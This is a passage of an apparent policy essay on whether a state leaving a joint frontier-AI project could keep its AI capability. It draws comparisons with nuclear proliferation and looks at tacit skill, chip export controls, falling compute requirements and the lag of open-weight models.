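If training a frontier model took skills that only practice could teach, a former partner might have the papers and still fail, as Iran's engineers did with their first centrifuges. The public record gives some support to this idea. In 2022 Meta's researchers released their logbook from training OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the error began to climb out of control, they went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the rate at which the weights changed. They relied largely on judgement to decide when to do this and how far back to go.

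Two years later Meta described training Llama 3 on more than 16,000 chips. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware, but engineers had to step in substantially only three times, and software handled the rest. As with PCR, a machine had taken over part of the skill. Moonshot's rule for keeping training stable likewise replaced judgement with a few lines of code. Idle clusters cost AI developers a lot of money, so they have a strong reason to automate such skills. Once automated, a skill is as easy to copy as any other program.

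Choosing which ideas to pursue may be harder to automate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of Google's most experienced AI engineers, said that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A researcher who has watched many such ideas succeed or fail probably develops a feel for which ones will work at scale. The same paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, and calls the skills needed to advance the frontier rare.

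Some of that experience is not strictly tacit, though. A researcher who knows that a certain technique fails above a certain size can say so in a sentence and save the listener an expensive experiment. In its workshop notes, the RAND team records a remark that somebody could share an insight in a 30-minute call, and stresses the value of knowing what does not work. Xuechen Li's slides, if xAI described them correctly, would have covered much of this in an hour. People who have this unwritten knowledge can write it down whenever they like. A partner could therefore take it home far more easily than the judgement of a weapons designer with ten years' training.

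DeepSeek is rough evidence that a team can acquire the craft without having worked at an American laboratory. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it hires mainly recent graduates and young researchers from Chinese universities, and by early 2025 it had a reasoning model that was competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks. The evidence is far from clean, because DeepSeek had thousands of chips to practise on, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think distillation from other reasoning models was part of its success.

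The evidence is thinnest on the questions that matter most. Meta's accounts are from 2022 and 2024 and mainly concern keeping a pretraining run going. They contain little about the long rounds of reinforcement learning that now account for much of a model's ability, or about how a research team decides what to try. They also don't show how long a competent group with the chips and the papers, but no experienced colleague, would take to catch up. For the comparable question about designing a bomb, the Nth Country Experiment at least gave a figure of three person-years.

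AI systems are also taking over some of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says they may come to do most of it, after which a group would need only compute, not human experts as well. Much of the research skill would then be in a model's weights. If a joint project gave its members only hosted access to the model, it could withdraw that skill by closing their accounts. But a member with a copy of the weights could keep using the model for research, and nobody could recall it as they could human experts.

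### Classifying ideas at birth

Because courts can do so little about ideas, some researchers have looked to the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the rule as a precedent for an international halt to frontier development. Most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a weapons design is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. The paper also suggests that authorities could review certain AI research before publication.

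The rule has a mixed record. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* recounts the main court case, from 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, was an amateur who had used interviews and public sources. A judge reluctantly blocked the article, reasoning that the danger lay in putting the pieces together. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published the article, about half a year late.

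Zhang and Henderson write about whether an AI model that explains how to build a bomb would break the Act, not whether a similar law should cover AI research, but their doubts apply there too. They question whether restricting information is the right tool when people can assemble the secret from open sources, and suggest that governments might do better to control what people do with it. For nuclear weapons, governments can fall back on controlling plutonium. Likewise, the better governments could control chips, the weaker and less urgent the case would be for treating AI methods as born secret.

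Applying the rule to AI would raise further problems:

- **Scope.** Few people need to know how to design a warhead, but the techniques that improve a frontier model also improve medical software and translation. The paper on verification itself notes that the later effects of a piece of research are hard to predict.
- **Rediscovery.** The same paper cites an estimate that developers could have found about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, an amount too small for anyone to detect reliably. A law can forbid a researcher to share an idea, but it can't stop someone abroad from having the same one.
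- **Habit.** Nuclear physicists had begun to withhold their results by 1940, before anyone had built a bomb. AI researchers have published openly for decades, and the existing papers would stay public whatever the law said.

The rule fits a joint project particularly badly. The 1954 Act kept the idea of automatically secret nuclear data from the McMahon Act, which had left British scientists with everything they already knew. A government that made AI methods automatically secret would have to exempt its partners' scientists so they could work. If the partnership failed, it would want those same scientists' knowledge back.

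## Whether chips restrict AI as fissile material restricts bombs

Advanced chips are harder to make than fissile material, so in one respect they restrict AI more tightly than plutonium and enriched uranium restrict bombs. But a simple bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1945, whereas the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. A shortage of chips can therefore keep a former partner from the frontier for a long time, but is much less likely to keep it from matching what frontier models could do a few years earlier.

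### The two inputs side by side

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Most states, with centrifuges | A handful of factories |
| Ease of hiding | A small centrifuge plant is easy to hide | A large cluster is hard to hide; one server is easy |
| Whether use consumes it | Yes, in a bomb | No |
| Civilian demand | Small at weapons grade | Enormous |
| Amount needed | Set largely by physics | Falls as methods improve |

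Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. The memory in these chips and the lithography machines that print their circuits also come from a handful of suppliers. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A former partner that left with a complete set of chip designs would still be many years from producing its own chips.

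A large cluster of chips is also easier to find than a small enrichment plant. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and drew over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is roughly 700 watts per H100 equivalent, so a cluster of 30,000 would draw about 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. By contrast, a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, according to Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

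Finding a cluster does not show what it is used for, though. Inspectors who find an undeclared centrifuge hall have a good idea of its purpose, but a hall full of chips might be running a bank's customer service.

Civilian demand makes chips harder to withhold as well as harder to interpret. A nuclear supplier can sell reactor fuel and refuse to sell weapons-grade uranium, but no similar line divides AI chips, and most of them are used for ordinary commercial work. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equivalent to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Banning chip sales to a former partner would therefore hurt its hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratory. The ban would also be easier to evade than one on weapons-grade uranium, because almost any company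 has an innocent reason to buy chips.

A ban on new chips works slowly because chips, unlike the plutonium in a bomb, can be reused. Cutting off a state's plutonium supply caps its arsenal at once, but a state with enough chips for one training run can do one run after another until the chips break down or become outdated.

### How much a bomb needs

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which it defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's missing stockpile were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with Grossi's remark about ten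 bombs.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that these figures allow for material lost in processing, so they are not the least that a bomb could use, though people often read them that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of 8 because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Skill can reduce the requirement somewhat. But a chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape, so no improvement in method will let a designer build a bomb with a few grams. The IAEA published its uranium figure in 1980 and still uses it.

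The effort needed to produce those kilograms has changed far more. According to Kemp, enrichment once took nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year, and in 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. Nuclear weapons have had their own version of algorithmic progress, but it made fissile material easier and cheaper to produce and left the amount needed for a bomb almost unchanged.

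### Kemp's study of centrifuges

Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that limited access to technology no longer reliably kept states from building the bomb. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that this barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

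Summaries of the article differ on how many countries managed largely on their own. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14 that obtained centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities, and adds that several of the others could have done without the help they received.

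A government contractor, Union Carbide, had warned American officials of this long before. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* quotes the company's declassified report, which concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant for a few weapons. Union Carbide thought even a relatively underdeveloped country could build one, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

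Kemp still saw one serious obstacle, the need to know how to run a research programme. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions had held them back. He also accepted that export controls make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to take other routes to a bomb, such as plutonium. A state that has to develop everything itself also spends longer finding and fixing faults, as Iran's engineers did.

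Kemp's evidence is better for some states than for others. Italy and Sweden are among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, and both had strong engineering industries. The claim that poorer countries could do the same is partly an extrapolation, but Kemp's argument that machine tools have improved while the basic centrifuge has stayed the same makes it reasonable. In any case, a former partner in a nuclear project would be better placed than most of the countries he studied, because its engineers would already have worked on the machines.

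If Kemp is right, the claim that chips restrict AI "as well as" fissile material restricts bombs understates how hard it is for a country to make its own chips. A supplier that refuses to sell enriched uranium to a former partner with trained centrifuge engineers may delay it by only a few years. A centrifuge plant may fit in a space the size of a cafeteria, but no country has built a leading chip industry on that scale, and China has spent heavily for years without matching the best foreign factories.

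### Why so few states have the bomb

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, attributes this to governments' choices rather than to the withholding of fissile material. Most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building a bomb, and almost all of them kept to that decision. About two dozen countries retain some of the necessary capability as a hedge.

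Forecasters in the early nuclear age expected nearly every state that could build nuclear weapons to do so. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the ability by the 1970s, and after India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more countries with both the ability and a motive. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since then, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Canada, Australia and Sweden all seriously considered or pursued a bomb, then stopped.

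Robichaud attributes their restraint to several causes. The superpowers protected allies that did without a bomb, and states that tried to build one in secret risked sanctions or air strikes. A norm against acquiring the weapons also developed around the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Export controls contributed by making a bomb harder to build, so choice and denial are not fully separate explanations. A government is more likely to decide against a bomb if building one would take fifteen years and lead other countries to stop trading with it.

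The restraint explanation still weakens the nuclear case for denial. Many states without bombs never tried hard to get plutonium, so they are not evidence that a lack of it stopped them. Members of a joint AI project also have little reason to expect restraint from a state that leaves, because it would probably still want AI. Britain, China and Israel all wanted a bomb badly enough to finish the work alone. A government that gave up AI would also lose something its companies use every day, whereas most governments hope never to use nuclear weapons.

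### What compute buys at the frontier and below it

On the AI side, the best evidence about how much compute matters comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated the training compute of each by multiplying its parameters by its tokens of training text and then by six, and compared the result with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They fitted this equation:

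ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The left side turns the score into log-odds, so the equation never predicts a score above 100 per cent. β₀ is a constant, and β₁ measures how much extra compute helps. The other three terms represent what lets a developer get more out of the same compute. δ covers methods that the whole field shared at the time of release, ν covers whatever the developer does better than others, and ε covers the rest, such as an unusually good or bad training run.

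Mertens and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.79. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would lift a model from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. They also estimated that improvements in shared methods between the first and last periods in their data had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, and that some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as small developers.

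For the best models, compute mattered more than all of this. Meta's Llama 2, the top model in the first period, scored 30 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last, scored 85 per cent with about 5,000 times as much training compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in performance.

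They then looked for the smallest training run by a major developer that reached a fairly low score of 15 per cent. Google's Flan-UL2 had needed about 10²³·¹ operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

Both sides of the argument about chips can cite these results. A state without huge amounts of compute falls behind the frontier however clever its engineers are, which supports Belfield's side. Horowitz and Kahn can point out that a state with a fiftieth of the compute could still reach the fixed score after waiting a year or two. The results do not conflict, because matching the leaders and reaching a given ability are different goals.

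The 50-fold figure also depends on a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model of 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on about 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as its teacher. At six operations per parameter per token, retraining the remaining 4 billion parameters took about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. This is close to the figure in the MIT data, which therefore seems to leave out the computation used to train the teacher. Nvidia had trained the teacher on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the same formula. A state starting from nothing could not have made Minitron with so little computation, but a former partner that had kept the weights of a large model could do something similar.

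The frontier result has weaknesses too. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, so the real frontier grew by less than 5,000-fold. The compute figures for the leading proprietary models are outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier, because they had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. When they added the ten reasoning models in their data, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale, though scale still mattered most.

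Chinese developers are a more recent test, since several have competed with far fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). The paper considers three ways to make up a tenfold gap in compute. Inventing better methods probably favours richer companies, because they can afford more experiments. Copying other people's methods helps both richer and poorer companies. Distillation helps poorer companies most, and Ho guesses that it shrinks the gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. A former partner with a tenth of the leaders' chips would therefore probably stay behind, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten.

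### A falling threshold

A worked example shows how a state can fall further behind the frontier and still gain the ability that its former partners wanted to deny it. Suppose that an ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that the largest training runs are also that size. Better methods halve the requirement every eight months, while the largest runs grow fivefold a year. Two years contain three halvings, so by then:

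- Compute needed for the ability: 10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations
- Compute in the largest run: 10²⁶ × 5² = 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest training run now uses 200 times the compute that the old ability requires. A state with an eighth of the original chips could not train that ability at the start but now can, although compared with the leaders' compute, its own has fallen from an eighth to a two-hundredth.

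Fivefold annual growth in training compute is a little faster than the historical rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a figure of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model.

The halving time matters more and is less certain. The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others of models released between 2012 and 2023, before reasoning models existed. Newer estimates differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the yearly improvement at only 2.1-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold; it measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish, and so includes gains from post-training. Ho's own best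 guess in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, was about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

The table applies each rate to the example, on the assumption that an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, the original run would have occupied 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

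| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6,600 |
| Eight-month halving | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,400 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

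Eight chips fit in one server, but it would be rash to plan on that row. MIRI's method follows whichever model reaches each level of ability with the least compute, so it probably includes models that learned from bigger ones, as Minitron did. Ho warns that all such estimates rest on little data and that benchmarks may exaggerate progress. Even so, at the slowest rate in the table, the requirement falls by more than three quarters in two years, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not fallen in a similar way.

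A state with few chips may benefit less from new algorithms than a state with many. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 88 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) come from changes that help more as training runs grow. For example, replacing an older type of network with the transformer cut the computation needed 6-fold at one very small scale and 26-fold at a scale thirty times larger. However, the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to a scale 100,000 times larger.

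A state that leaves its partners also has to learn the new methods. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Former partners that kept their new techniques secret might therefore slow that fall for the state that left, at least until the techniques leaked, but they could not reverse it. Barnett classes the spread of AI hardware as difficult to undo and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to undo.

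### Who has the chips in late 2026

American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, puts the US share of frontier compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent, the European Union's at less than 5 per cent and everyone else's at about 5 per cent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A medium-sized state that left a joint project with the United States would start with very little compute of its own.

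China's share may be somewhat higher than it looks, because the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out smuggled chips. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could also rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

The US Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026 by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera report. The rule also restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's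 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, even though the US government had allowed the sales.

Rented chips are in one way easier to deny than chips a state owns, because the data centre can close the customer's account, but it is hard to find out who the customer is. A ban also has to cover more than its target. Under the new rule, five countries that are not the target now need licences. Members of a joint project would have to persuade many outsiders to go along with a ban on a former partner, and some of those outsiders would lose business.

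China's own chips have not yet filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American export-control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were higher. Even if each chip matched an H100, 200,000 would be little more than 1 per cent of the world total in January 2026. In April 2026 Ho thought the gap between American and Chinese compute was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding production. He was less sure about the longer run. If China, with its money and engineers, needs that long, a smaller state probably could not supply itself. It might eventually buy chips from China, though, and its former partners would then no longer control its supply.

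Smuggling weakens the controls but does not make them useless. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, too few for the original training run in the example but more than enough two years later if the compute needed halves every eight months. Authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), this is part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies that officials suspect of diverting chips to China, though an investigation does not establish that Megaspeed did so.

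Nuclear suppliers had the same trouble with Khan. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that when he offered old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market, Iraq declined because it feared a trap, but Iran and Libya bought them. Iran kept its machines, but Britain and the United States later persuaded Libya to dismantle its programme, and most of the equipment went to America. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders recovered shared nuclear technology, and they needed Libya's consent to do it.

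Checking where chips are would make smuggling harder. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that can check a chip's location by timing signals, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Customers choose whether to install it, so it will mostly confirm the location of chips whose owners have nothing to hide. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Partners in a joint project could agree to require these checks from the start, when every member still has a reason to accept them.

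### Running a model takes far fewer chips

Most of the case for denying chips is about training. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so a government that wants to stop a former partner from training one can watch for large data centres and chip orders. To stop the partner from running a model it already has, the government would have to account for individual servers, which are no easier to find than a small centrifuge plant and much easier to buy.

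A fixed stock of chips also becomes more useful for inference over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware, which would not help a state under embargo, but the paper attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. After two years, a state that could obtain the newer, more efficient open-weight models could do about nine times as much work at the same level of performance on the same server.

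The number of chips still limits how much a state can do with a model, and reasoning models increase the demand for chips because they perform better when they use more compute to answer. Two states with identical weights may therefore get different results if one has a thousand times as many chips. For a state that wants AI to speed up its own AI research, that difference could matter as much as having a newer generation of model.

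By refusing chips, former partners can limit the scale on which a state uses a model it already holds, whereas refusing plutonium does not weaken a bomb the state has already built. Refusing chips works only if the state has not stockpiled them beforehand. Barnett expects governments to stockpile chips if they see restrictions coming, and a member planning to leave a joint project would see them coming before anyone else.

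## How quickly each kind of knowledge goes out of date

A state that kept a bomb design from 1945 could still use it to destroy a city if it had the plutonium, whereas the best AI model of late 2024 is now worse than models anyone can download for free. AI know-how may therefore be easier to recall than nuclear know-how, in the sense that it loses value while the former partner still holds it.

The argument rests on a point Horowitz and Kahn make against nuclear-style controls: the value of AI, like that of combustion engines or electricity, depends on how well it performs. An AI company or a military hacking unit competes with rivals that keep improving.

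The data behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) give an idea of how quickly AI models improve. The data are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 17 months later, scores 159. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. Small models also catch up with older large ones. GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model from March 2026, scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model seven months earlier.

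Nuclear knowledge ages a little. The bomb that Livermore's beginners designed was too big for a missile, and an aeroplane carrying it would face much better air defences now than in 1945. But the physics has not changed, and a centrifuge design from the 1960s still enriches uranium. Nuclear skill fades when nobody practises it, as happened with Fogbank. A state can prevent that by continuing the work, but an AI model falls behind newer ones even while it is in use.

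Some training methods go out of date faster than others. Most language models still use the transformer, which dates from 2017. The Chinchilla rule of 2022, which recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter, has lasted less well. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports that by August 2025 developers were training open-weight models on about 20 times more text per parameter than the rule suggests, probably because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. A scientist who left a project in 2022 and stuck to the rule would have built needlessly expensive models to run.

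### What inside information is worth

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated how far ahead of outsiders the employees of AI companies are in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which he wrote with a colleague. His median guess is that a job at a frontier company, with the access to private information that employees normally get, would be worth as much to him as a crystal ball showing everything he would know 2.5 months from now. The company staff he has asked tend to give similar answers, but he is not very sure of the figure and would like somebody to do a proper survey.

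The estimate covers only information that helps make AI go well. Of this information, Shlegeris thinks the most valuable that employees have is how companies train their models to behave safely and what problems come up. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes next, and algorithms and model designs come last. A state leaving a joint project would probably rank training methods much higher. For example, Shlegeris does not think it matters much that developers keep their mix of training data secret, but somebody trying to train a competing model would want to know it.

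Shlegeris also talks to company researchers all the time and hears industry gossip, so he would gain less from a job inside a company than most outsiders would. And he doesn't count the use of a company's newest models, which a member of a joint project would presumably have had. For these reasons, a departing partner's knowledge would probably keep its value for longer than 2.5 months.

Some past secrets lasted longer. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its work on o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months, because its competitors are too close, so he expects the employees' advantage to shrink in the near term.

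The gap between what insiders and outsiders know might later grow much larger. If one company's AI systems sped up its research so much that it got far ahead of its competitors, it would be under less pressure to release its models, and outsiders would learn about them later. Each month of delay would also matter more, because research would be moving faster. A state that left the leading project at that point would quickly fall behind its former partners, but it might stay ahead of everyone else for longer.

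### How long free models take to catch up

A former partner's copy of a model stops giving it an advantage over the rest of the world once anyone can download an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long this takes. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, took the scores of open-weight models on a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well.

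On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model.

Edwards and Emberson avoid this problem by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Their test is lenient, because it counts an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

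The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Edwards and Emberson plausibly suggest that this is because developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on public tests.

CAISI, a US government body that runs its own evaluations, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In its later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, it found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

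For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and about as well on the 32-step attack as one released nearly seven months before it. Lee and Barry found a similar result for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

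AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model, matched an Anthropic model on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released its model about five months before Kimi's weights came out. Raschka's index puts Kimi only two months behind the frontier when its weights were released, so general benchmarks may make a model look closer to the frontier than it is at a specific difficult task.

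| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
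| Lee and Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Apart from Amazon's Ergo, the open-weight models named here are Chinese, so these figures also show roughly how far China's published models trail the leading American ones. They probably understate the full gap, because companies do not release all their best models. A member of a joint project might have had access to the unreleased models too, and a copy of one would take longer to go out of date.

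On these figures, a copy of a newly released frontier model would be better than any open-weight model for three to ten months. After that, the holder could switch to the best open-weight model, so it would still have good AI as its copy aged. Its former partners' lead over it could therefore grow no larger than their lead over the best open-weight models. That lead has been fairly stable, even though the largest training runs have grown rapidly. Epoch AI's earlier study found that it averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

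The lead would widen if developers stopped publishing weights. Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba and Meta had shown signs of moving towards closed models, though companies often change their minds about this.

The training methods a former partner learned might stay valuable longer than its copy of the weights. Shlegeris points out that developers of open-weight models have probably relied a good deal on distillation. Their models may therefore be closer to the frontier than their methods are.

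### Secrets that others find for themselves

Another laboratory can independently discover a method that has been kept secret. According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. A partner that had left with that result, believing it was secret, would have had less of an advantage than it thought.

Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of seeing OpenAI's o1. They still had to work out which techniques worked, and Ho says that even a laboratory that knew the method on the first day would need perhaps three months for a new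 training run.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased AI models they were testing had helped them separately find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but both had made this kind of discovery in recent months with similar tools. They also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. The two companies are withholding their methods, which may delay others from making the same discovery but can't prevent it.

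The two companies are also helping to make the discovery less useful. By the first half of 2027 they plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics and lack these weaknesses, and they support the US government's call for others to move faster as well. Once most of the internet has switched, knowing about the flaws will be far less useful, though a spy who had recorded old messages might still be able to read them. No similar change to a city would stop an old bomb design from working on it.

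A bomb also loses less of its value than a training method does when a rival develops the same thing independently. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, but American weapons still deterred an attack. A training method stops giving a laboratory an edge once a rival develops it too.

### Old models that can still do harm

A model that has fallen behind its rivals may still be good enough for somebody who wants to do harm. AISI warns that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and a copy held by a former partner would create a similar risk.

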